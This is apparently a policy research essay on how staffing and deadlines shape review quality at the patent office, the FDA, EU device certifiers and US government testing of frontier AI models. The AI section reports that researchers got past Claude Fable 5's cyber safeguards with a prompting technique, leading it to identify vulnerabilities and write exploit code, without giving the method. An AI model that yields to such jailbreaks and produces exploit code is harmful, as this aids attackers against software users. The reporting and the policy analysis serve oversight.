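This influence can lead an agency to neglect work that its funders have no reason to request, even if its budget is growing and no decision on a particular drug changes. A committee of the National Academies found that the FDA's drug centre had grown substantially, but mostly to shorten reviews and do related work, such as meeting with companies and writing guidance for them. The committee worried that the centre lacked the resources to detect the risks of new drugs promptly once they were on the market.

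Later agreements partly corrected this. Under the terms that took effect in 2002, fees paid for safety work during a drug's first two years on the market, or three years for potentially dangerous drugs. The FDA has published its proposed terms for 2028 to 2032, and Congress has until the end of September 2027 to renew the program.

### Proposed reforms

For patents, Frakes and Wasserman want applicants to pay the full cost of examination when they file. The office could then afford to examine each new application without needing to grant patents to fund the work. They would abolish the issue fee and keep renewal fees, which encourage owners to give up patents they no longer need. The office could not use renewal fees to fund itself, but some of that money could subsidize small firms and individual inventors.

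A smaller version of this reform could backfire. Frakes and Wasserman point out that if the office raised examination fees only partway and cut later fees, it would run short of money less often. But each patent would bring in less money, so when the office did run short, it would have to grant more patents to close the same gap.

Higher filing fees might also discourage good applications. Frakes and Wasserman expect little effect even if the fees double or triple, because lawyers account for most of the cost of getting a patent. A separate study of the patent office's discounts offers some support for their view. The researchers thought outreach and a simpler process would do more to attract new inventors than further fee cuts, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Fee Report* (2025).

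Limits on repeat filings would let the patent office close a case by refusing it. The office tried to introduce limits by regulation in 2007, but a court blocked the rules the day before they would have taken effect, and the office withdrew them in 2009. Congress might have to change the law to allow limits. They could also hurt applicants with good reasons to file again, such as drug companies that apply early and narrow their claims as they learn more about a compound.

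The office could instead charge the full cost of each repeat filing. This would pay for the extra reviews without removing anyone's right to refile, although the office would still have to find enough qualified examiners. The USPTO's fee study suggests considering an additional charge for continuation patents, which come from one kind of repeat application. As IPWatchdog explains, these patents almost always expire before all their renewal fees fall due, so the office is less likely to recover its costs.

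Funding review through general taxation would completely remove the link between decisions and income. It would also leave the agency dependent on Congress, which repeatedly took money from the patent office while its backlog was growing. If a shortage of money leads an office to lower its standards, a poorly funded agency that relies on taxes could make more false approvals than a well-funded one that relies on fees.

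Funding drug reviews through taxes would address the industry's role in the negotiations, but reviewers would still be hurried if Congress kept the same deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues' results suggest that the same amount of tax money would speed up reviews about as much as fees do. Congress could also keep the fees but set the goals without the companies, so that the agency would keep its reviewers and the industry would lose its main source of influence.

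## What auditors and reviewers report from inside the agencies

Researchers who study grant rates and safety records can show that hurried reviewers decide differently, but they have to infer what those reviewers left out. Auditors can ask reviewers directly and read an agency's internal records. They can learn which steps reviewers skip and why, but little about how many decisions were wrong.

### What patent examiners leave out

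The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. For its 2016 report *Patent Office Should Define Quality, Reassess Incentives, and Improve Clarity*, it surveyed a random sample of 3,336 patent examiners with at least a year's service, and 80 percent replied. About 70 percent of examiners said they had less time than they needed for a thorough examination with a typical workload, including 27 percent who said they had "much less". Another 19 percent said they had about the right amount, and 11 percent said they had more than they needed.

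More than 70 percent had also worked voluntary or unpaid overtime in the previous six months to meet their minimum targets. Frakes and Wasserman's promotion studies don't count this overtime, because they use the hours the office allots rather than the hours examiners work. If examiners make up some of the time they lose on promotion by working evenings, their working hours fall by less than their allotted hours, and each hour of work lost would do more damage than the studies suggest.

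Examiners spend some of their time on applicants' paperwork. In a companion GAO report, 82 percent of examiners said that in the previous quarter they had at least sometimes received what they considered an excessive number of earlier documents from an applicant. Applicants generally do not have to explain why a document is relevant, so an examiner may have to read dozens to find the few that matter. Applicants can also file as many claims as they like if they pay extra fees, but the examiner gets no extra time unless a supervisor grants it.

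Examiners cut back most on difficult searches. Under the office's manual, they should consider American patents, foreign patents and other publications unless they are reasonably certain that they would find nothing more relevant. Yet while 99 percent always or often search American patents and applications, 67 percent do so for foreign patents and only 20 percent for foreign-language publications other than patents. About half find it hard to get relevant results from those publications. Nearly all examiners say American patents are usually the most relevant documents they consider, but examiners who rarely search other sources would tend to think this whether or not it was true.

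Nearly 70 percent of examiners felt at least "a little" pressure to avoid time-consuming letters to applicants, and 35 percent felt a moderate amount or a lot. A few examiners told GAO that unlimited requests for further examination encourage them to grant a patent instead of issuing a final rejection. The patent office received about 111,000 such requests in fiscal year 2015, and about 11,000 were the applicant's third for the same application.

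In 2015, the patent office's economists found that patents from senior examiners had 26 percent higher odds of ending up in an infringement lawsuit than similar patents from junior examiners. Officials told GAO that the likely reason was the extra time and supervision junior examiners receive, though they did not say how much was due to each. This admission is more persuasive than examiners' own accounts of time pressure, because examiners would benefit from longer time allocations and the office's managers have the opposite interest.

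### How the patent office scores its own work

The patent office's bonuses closely fit the conditions in which Holmstrom and Milgrom expect workers to neglect unmeasured tasks. Between fiscal years 2009 and 2013, examiners received an average of more than $6,000 a year for meeting production and timeliness goals, according to Commerce Department inspector general figures that GAO cites. The office paid no bonus for high-quality work, although quality made up 35 percent of an examiner's annual rating.

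GAO returned to the subject in April 2025 and found much the same problem, according to IPWatchdog's *GAO Says USPTO Falls Short on Oversight, Patent Quality Efforts* (2025). Nearly 50 examiners took part in six focus groups. Most said that their ratings still depended mainly on "counts", the credits they earn for completing each stage of a review, and that this led them to spend too little time on difficult searches. Focus groups of this size can help explain how a practice works, but they are not a good way to estimate how common it is.

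The audit also found that the office's main check on individual examiners is unreliable. Supervisors do not have to choose cases at random and can leave out errors they have found, so they can produce a good score for almost any examiner. Some gave examiners a passing score even though every case they reviewed contained a mistake. Such a pass might sometimes be fair, since not all mistakes are serious, but the auditors concluded that the scores probably overstate how well examiners meet the office's standards.

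The office's published figures also make its patents look better than they are, because it reports compliance with each of four legal requirements separately. In fiscal year 2023 those rates ranged from 92 to 98 percent, but only 84 percent of patents met all four requirements. Most of the gap comes from combining the four rates. If 96 percent of patents met each requirement and the failures were unrelated, about 85 percent would meet all four. At the 2023 rate, about 58,000 of the 365,000 patents the office granted in fiscal year 2024 would fail at least one requirement.

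The 84 percent figure records the opinion of a second reviewer, who also has limited time, can miss an old document in an obscure journal, and may sometimes object wrongly, so it is not the true rate of correct approvals. An agency could learn more by having two reviewers independently examine the same random sample. The defects that only one of them finds would give some idea of how many both missed. Francis Hagel, commenting on IPWatchdog's article, described a somewhat similar practice at the European Patent Office, where panels of two senior examiners and two outside patent attorneys audit randomly selected cases and usually agree about the problems.

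### Higher targets and a smaller backlog

The patent office has recently been trying to speed up. Its backlog of unexamined applications grew from 522,149 in 2018 to 837,928 in January 2025. It then fell to 788,229 by September 2025, according to the law firm Sughrue's *USPTO Update* (2025), and to 776,995 by April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Celebrates Progress on Backlog of Applications* (2026). The office has nearly 9,000 examiners, so about 86 applications are waiting for each one.

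In spring 2025 the USPTO began cutting the time examiners could spend on anything other than examination, such as educational programs with industry. It also offered bonuses for extra work in the fields with the longest queues. According to slides from USPTO (2025), more than 2,400 examiners had volunteered by May and had examined over 4,300 applications.

On 1 October 2025 the US patent office raised the minimum performance standard from 95 to 100 percent of an examiner's production goal. The lawyers Datta and Shinbashi (2026) add that examiners now get one paid hour to interview the applicant in each new case or repeat examination, and need a supervisor's approval for more. The office did not raise pay to match the higher standard, according to JD Supra's *2025 USPTO Recap*. The office's 2026 budget allows for 1,500 new examiners, who will need training before they can help much.

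Under the old standard, an examiner allotted 23.4 hours per application could average 24.6 hours without a poor rating. The new standard removes the extra 1.2 hours, about half of the 2.5 hours that the office added between fiscal years 2010 and 2012. At the illustrative detection rate used earlier, an examiner who had been working at the minimum would miss 31 percent of defects instead of 29 percent. Examiners who already exceeded their goals would not be affected.

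Examiners and applicants use interviews to clear up misunderstandings and agree on narrower claims. With less time to talk under the interview limit, they may need more rounds of letters, or the examiner may allow a claim that a longer conversation would have narrowed.

Under one of the changes, supervisors must now review every letter to an applicant, including those from senior examiners who used to sign their own. This should improve quality if there are enough supervisors and they have enough time for each letter. A supervisor who has to approve twice as many letters in the same week may read them faster.

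USPTO says it has reduced the backlog while exceeding all its quality targets for the year. In a USPTO statement, its director, John Squires, promised to "both eliminate choking backlogs AND improve quality". The office can do both, because bonuses and transfers can add hours of examination without shortening any review. About four-fifths of the fall in the backlog since January 2025 also came before the higher standard took effect, so the reduction began without it. But the quality targets are for compliance with the law's requirements, and GAO had criticized the office for having no target for patents that meet all of them at once.

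Researchers could use October 2025 as another natural experiment by comparing the same examiners' decisions before and after the change. The effect of the higher standard would be hard to separate from the effects of the extra supervision and the interview limit, which began at about the same time. Examiners who had comfortably exceeded the old standard would make a useful comparison group, because they faced the other changes but did not have to speed up.

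### Missing staff at the FDA

The FDA began laying off 3,500 people in April 2025, and others retired or resigned. Its drug centre had five directors that year, according to BioSpace's *Deep dive*. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

It is hard to tell whether this loss caused many missed deadlines, though a loss on this scale should have. In June 2025 the commissioner, Marty Makary, said the agency was on track to meet all its goal dates, according to Fierce Pharma's *Marty Makary talks DOGE cuts, new voucher program*. The investment bank RBC Capital Markets found that the agency missed 11 percent of its goal dates in the third quarter, up from an average of 4 percent. Approvals fell from about 87 to 73 percent of decisions, as Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* reports.

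Counts for the whole year look better. *It's About Time* (Silverman and Pham, 2026) reports that the FDA met nearly all its goals for novel products in 2025. Of the 53 novel drugs and biologics approved that year, only two took more than twelve months after the agency accepted the application, according to an Endpoints News analysis described in The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. The agency itself reported that it met or exceeded eight of ten review goals in the fiscal year ending September 2025.

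These findings can all be true. A bad quarter has less effect on an annual average, and a count of approved drugs leaves out any that are still waiting after a missed deadline. The FDA can also extend a deadline by three months, and a decision that meets the later date counts as on time.

Several companies received such extensions after the layoffs. The FDA extended its review for Rhythm Pharmaceuticals by three months because the company had sent additional analyses of existing trial data, according to Fierce Biotech's *Praxis faces FDA decision delay as analysts point finger at agency layoffs*. KalVista said the FDA had blamed "heavy workload and limited resources" for its delay. Some extensions are surely justified, and taking longer is safer than approving a drug without reading the new material. To find out whether understaffing has made extensions more common, outsiders would need the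 number granted each year, the reasons for them, and the share of deadlines met.

Many of those who left may not have been reviewers. But, as in the queue model, steady review times cannot show whether the remaining staff worked longer hours or read less of each application. Staff losses can also leave performance data incomplete. The FDA's 2025 report on generic animal drugs had official performance data only up to 7 September, three weeks before the fiscal year ended, because of staff departures and faults in the agency's reporting system.

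### Reviews in one or two months

While the FDA was losing staff, it promised some companies much faster decisions. In June 2025 it announced the Commissioner's National Priority Vouchers, which set a target of one to two months for reviewing drugs that served national priorities such as affordability, domestic manufacturing or an unmet medical need. The fastest ordinary reviews take at least six months. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* says these drugs must meet the same legal standards as others. Review teams make their own recommendations and discuss them with a council of senior officials, and then the relevant part of the agency decides.

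Few of the early approvals came within two months of the voucher. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that opposes the program, compiled the dates in *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026). The first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the voucher was announced, with a range of 3 to 189 days. These intervals are a poor measure of how long reviewers spent, because companies have up to two years to apply after receiving a voucher, and the drug approved after three days must already have been through most of its review.

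By January 2026, at least seven drugs in the program had started the approval process, and the FDA had pushed back its decision on four of them, according to internal documents reported by Reuters. Reviewers delayed Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield by more than a month because of reports of side effects, including a death. They delayed bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for a rare blood disorder, by two weeks because they doubted the trial data and wanted to check whether people might abuse the drug. The FDA later rejected bitopertin, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher*. At least in these cases, the target did not stop reviewers from raising objections.

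Officials told the Associated Press that reviewers had heard they could skip important steps to get products to market faster, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. According to news reports that CSPI cites, Sanofi asked to withdraw Tzield from the program because a political appointee had become involved in the review. Such sources are often anonymous and may be the employees who most dislike the program. Reuters's account of the delays is more reliable than a general complaint about pressure because Reuters had seen documents.

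The program may also have slowed reviews of other drugs. The FDA's dermatology division reportedly had to work exclusively on bitopertin for a time, and still asked for more time. If a division works on only one application, its others wait, and a study of the voucher drugs alone would not detect those delays. FDA officials described a similar problem to GAO in 2016, saying that an earlier voucher program for children's diseases interfered with their ability to set priorities by public health need.

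McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that by November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have. The agency had awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May. Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the program, but the health department denies this. Career scientists have taken back control of the timelines for the nine drugs still in the program, and the council has gone dormant, as Kuntz (2026) also reports in *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative*.

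It is too early to say whether the approved drugs are less safe. Even with years of data, twelve drugs would be too few to reveal a doubling of the risk. Some of the twelve were new doses or uses of established medicines, which should have fewer unexpected effects than new drugs.

### Europe postpones its own rule

The FDA's delays affected individual drugs. In Europe, the queue for medical devices grew so long that legislators changed the law.

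European manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organization that a national authority has approved to assess devices. Most notified bodies are private, and the manufacturer chooses one and pays it. In 2017, after scandals that included breast implants filled with industrial silicone, the European Union adopted a stricter regulation. Devices already on sale needed new certificates, and notified bodies had to requalify before they could issue any, so the work increased while the number of organizations that could do it temporarily fell.

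By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. More than 21,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire between the start of 2023 and May 2024. The Commission expected that, at the current pace, notified bodies would have issued only about 7,000 new certificates by then. Hospitals could have lost access to thousands of devices, including many that worked well.

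In March 2023 legislators postponed the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. To qualify for the extension, a manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by September 2024. The device also had to keep meeting the old rules and pose no unacceptable risk.

This differs from the errors that hurried reviewers make. Even if a notified body examined every file carefully and never approved a bad device, a device that would fail the new standard could stay on sale for years because nobody had reached its file. The default for existing devices had changed from removal to continued sale. Judging the system therefore requires counting the products still on sale under the old rules as well as checking the quality of new certificates.

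Postponement may have been the right decision. Many of the devices had been in use for years, so doctors knew something about their risks, and a sudden shortage could have harmed more patients than the remaining defects. Manufacturers shared the blame with the notified bodies, since many were slow to prepare their applications. But each extension gives manufacturers a reason to expect another, and those who prepared on time have paid for work that their competitors could put off.

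Manufacturers paid for each assessment, but these fees did not prevent the bottleneck because notified bodies needed qualified assessors and official authorization before they could take on more work, and both took time to obtain. A regulator introducing a new requirement could reduce this risk by staggering deadlines across small groups of products and confirming that there are enough reviewers before each deadline.

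## Government testing of AI models: staff, time and caseload

As of December 2026, no US law requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. Government staff test many frontier models before release, but companies take part voluntarily, and officials have intervened when a particular model worried them. AI review is therefore much less settled than the review of patents, drugs or medical devices, but it already has a time limit and very few reviewers.

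### The order of 2 June 2026

The main rules come from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, decides which models qualify.

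Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model they are building is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days. This period comes before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", organizations that the government helps to choose, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days. The White House pulled it on 21 May after Trump objected that it would hinder American companies competing with China, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, as the lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

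The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The law firm WilmerHale concludes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government has no veto and that developers still control when they release. On paper, models are therefore released by default, even if the testers have not finished. Arnold & Porter note that the order does not say what might happen to a company that declines to take part.

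The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA both help set the threshold and decide which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. It accepts that this would add time and expense to a review that has to fit into 30 days.

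The White House met its August deadline for the AI testing framework but would not disclose the contents, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

Some details of the framework came out of a White House meeting with more than ten AI companies on 4 August. It covers only closed models, which users reach through a company's own service, according to Gao's *White House Summons AI Giants to Closed-Door Meeting* (2026, in Chinese). It leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. This keeps the caseload down but exempts the models that are hardest to withdraw after a mistake, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Gao also reports that the White House had not put any single office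 in charge.

### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The government intervened in two releases before the framework existed. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organizations for defensive work.

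On 12 June the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It also said its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch.

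Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

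Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. It stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, as Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

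If Anthropic's account is right, this was a false refusal, because the government took a model off the market over a weakness that gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic is not a neutral source, and the government has not published its own evidence. The government's testers seem to have had little say in the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that they had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, but that the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among the president's advisers. More review hours would not have improved the decision, because other people made it on other grounds.

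While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI had already been previewing the model with the government for a month. On 26 June it gave access to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

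The testing centre ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI then scheduled the general release for 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

Officials contradicted each other about whether the government approves AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A week later, a White House official said OpenAI had not received approval, because "no such permission is required or granted".

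Critics said this amounted to licensing. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who described a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the licensing "informal" and complained that it had no consistent rules. The government had published no criteria, and companies could not appeal. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

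The critics' description fits the Fable case better, since Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI received a request. But OpenAI's request came less than two weeks after its main competitor had lost its best models overnight, so refusing would have been risky. For about a month, the default for these models was to wait. No rule specified how long the government could take or what a company had to show, whereas a patent applicant at least receives written reasons for a rejection.

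### Who does the testing

The testing centre, called CAISI during the events of June, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads the government's unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

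NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Anthropic says it has worked with the government on such tests for nearly two years. If the 40 evaluations cover the same period, the centre has completed about two a month. That is only a rough guide to its workload, because some evaluations may take far more work than others.

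The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants Congress to expand the centre, has estimated what the centre's official tasks would cost. The table compares these estimates with actual and proposed budgets.

| | Yearly funding |
|---|---|
| CAISSI in fiscal year 2026 | $15 million |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House bill) | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal centre | $26 million |
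| President's request for fiscal year 2027 | $27 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80–90 million |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped centre | $84 million |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million |

The $15 million consists of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for at most 43 people and leave nothing for computing. IFP's larger budget includes $52 million for its four main areas of work, enough for about 150 people. The rest would pay for computing, contractors and support staff. IFP advocates expansion, so it has little reason to keep its estimate low, but the British government spends about the same.

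The administration wrote its $27 million request before Anthropic and OpenAI released the models that caused this year's alarm about cyberattacks. Part of the extra money would pay for faster testing of frontier models, but it would not produce experienced evaluators immediately. CAISI also has a limited hiring pool, because it employs only US citizens and NIST requires them to work in person.

The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November the head of NIST was still filling in as director, ABC News reports in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

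In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies carry out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarizes. The halt may not cover every model, since NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. But it removes outsiders' main way to check the centre's work. Frakes and Wasserman could compare American patents with European decisions on the same inventions because both offices publish their results, and no one can do the same for AI models if the assessments stay secret.

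In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News reports that two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or play down findings to suit the industry. Others hope that the move will bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. The testers had little influence in June, when they were further from the people making decisions, but moving closer makes it easier for those people to pressure them.

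The UK institute has more than three times CAISSI's staff, according to Transformer. Like CAISSI, it cannot block a model, but it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISSI. This suggests that the extra staff help the institute find more vulnerabilities, although CAISSI may have reported problems privately.

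Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI pays a fee for CAISI's reviews, but the centre depends on developers in other ways. Developers choose whether to provide a model and can stop cooperating, which gives the testers a reason to avoid upsetting them. Anthropic has also promised staff and computing power for government tests. IFP also supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could help fund NIST's work. That would ease the shortage of money but could increase the dependence on industry.

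### How many hours each model gets

Suppose CAISI can assign 12 evaluators to new models. If each works 160 hours a month, the team has 1,920 hours a month. A single model could receive all of that time, but three models that arrive together would get 640 hours each if the time were split evenly.

The search model gives a rough estimate of how much that weakens testing. The table starts from an assumed 10 percent chance that a team spending 1,920 hours on a model misses a given dangerous ability or a hole in the safeguards. It then applies the same detection rate to the three time limits that officials and industry discussed for the June order.

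| Time limit | Total hours | Chance of a miss, one model | Chance of a miss, three at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 960 | 32% | 68% |
| 30 days | 1,920 | 10% | 46% |
| 90 days | 5,760 | 0.1% | 10% |

A team testing three models at once under a 90-day limit can give each as much attention as it would give a single model in 30 days. The 0.1 percent figure is too optimistic, because some dangers will not show up in any test the team knows how to run. The table is also based on every hour being equally productive, but a team that already has good tests may learn a lot about a new model in the first few days.

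Computers can do much of the testing. OpenAI used more than 700,000 graphics-processor hours on automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards. But people still have to interpret the results. IFP notes that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem or failed because the question was faulty. Staff also have to build new tests and write up their findings, so they probably have fewer hours for each model than in this example.

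The number of models that need review depends mainly on where the government sets its threshold. The next table uses simple assumptions about release schedules. Its last column shows how often a new model would arrive during another model's 30-day review if arrivals were random.

| Which models need review | Models a year | Average hours per model | Chance another is already under review |
|---|---|---|---|
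| Models that set a new record for cyberattack ability (three developers, two each) | 6 | 3,840 | 39% |
| Every flagship (six developers, one each quarter) | 24 | 960 | 86% |
| Every size of every flagship (three sizes each) | 72 | 320 | Over 99% |

The six developers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They signed a White House safety commitment in September, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment centres on independent audits and internal controls. The three sizes are based on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI sells as Sol, Terra and Luna. With only six models a year, the team could not use all 3,840 hours within a 30-day window, so it would have time left to develop better tests.

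With 24 models a year, each would get on average half the hours in the original example. The threshold is secret, but the order covers only advanced cyber capabilities, so the current caseload is probably between 6 and 24 models a year. Adding biological weapons or loss of control over AI systems to the benchmark could bring in more models, and each model would need more tests.

A fixed threshold would also cover more models every year, since ordinary models soon match the abilities of last year's best. The agency could raise the threshold to keep its caseload steady, which would make sense if the older abilities had turned out to be harmless or if defenses against them had become adequate. If it raised the threshold only because it was short of staff, models with the same dangerous abilities would go unreviewed because those abilities had become common.

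Models may also need more than one review. CAISSI tested Fable's safeguards again after Anthropic changed them. Patent examiners similarly see rejected applications return. If every model needed a second review of the same length, the caseload would double.

Averages don't show the busiest weeks. In June 2026 the government was negotiating over Fable's safeguards and examining GPT-5.6 at the same time. Competing developers often release models close together, so overlaps are probably more common than the table suggests. The agency could ask companies to book review dates, but under a voluntary system a company worried about a competitor's launch can ignore its booking.

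### China's filing system

China already has a mandatory approval regime for AI services, with a much larger caseload. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services for the Chinese public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities.

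The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, reported that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Another 105 products that relied on an already filed model went through a simpler registration with local offices in 2024. If the 12 evaluators in the example had to review 238 services a year, they would have about 97 hours for each.

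China can handle such numbers partly because applicants do most of the testing. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a provider assembles at least 2,000 test questions and checks that at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers are acceptable. The tests mostly cover prohibited content, including political content, and the standard does not require anything like CAISI's search for dangerous abilities. The counts therefore show how many cases a broad rule can generate, and can't be used to estimate how many in-depth reviews an agency could do.

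China's separate rules on registering algorithms give the authorities 30 working days once a file is complete. As with the FDA's goal dates, applicants can wait much longer than the official period, because the time they spend correcting an incomplete file does not count.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would give AI review a legal basis, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) surveys three of them: the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

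Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to drug regulation, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A shortage of reviewers would mainly delay releases, unless a deadline or political pressure led them to approve models they had not finished testing. The number of reviewers would effectively limit how many advanced models companies could release each year.

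Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The government could still block a dangerous model, but without a binding standard, reviewers and companies would have more room to argue about what counts as dangerous, and false approvals would be harder to count.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could learn about a model during its development, as FDA reviewers do when they follow a drug's trials, and would already know something about it when the 30 days begin. However, dividing 12 evaluators among six companies would put only two at each. Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff every day may also become reluctant to disappoint them. The draft would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and make developers liable for unintentional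 harm that their models cause to third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, giving the government time to hire, but companies would release several generations of models in the meantime.

The draft Great American AI Act, by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, would give much of the work to private auditors. According to Transformer, it would move CAISSI out of NIST and have it license and oversee organizations that audit models. Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Using private auditors would ease the shortage of government staff, but they can also become a bottleneck, as private reviewers did under Europe's medical-device rules.

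The draft would authorize $100 million for the centre, but it has little chance in this Congress because most Democrats object to how far it would override state laws. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Lawmakers wanted more, but House rules limit the amount to the Appropriations Committee's ceiling. At $350,000 per employee, the extra $5 million would pay for about 14 people.

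## Controlled experiments on AI help for reviewers

An agency that cannot hire enough reviewers may turn to AI-assisted review, in which an AI system searches, summarises, tests or recommends and a person decides. Experiments that assign this help at random give the best evidence of its effects. Researchers have run very large randomised trials in breast screening and in the review of scientific papers, and many smaller experiments in medical diagnosis, but have done much less on patents.

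### Searching for earlier inventions

In *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020) had participants search for prior art with either a machine-learning tool or a traditional keyword tool. A keyword search works only if the searcher knows which words to try. The machine-learning tool looked for documents similar to the application, but the applicant chooses how the application is worded. An inventor who calls a spring "a resilient energy-storing member" makes older patents on springs harder to find.

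Choudhury and colleagues call this problem input incompleteness, and note that applicants may cause it on purpose. The tool favored documents whose wording resembled the claims, which were not always the most relevant. Participants needed knowledge of the field to correct for this. For example, an expert knows the other names for a spring and can search for them.

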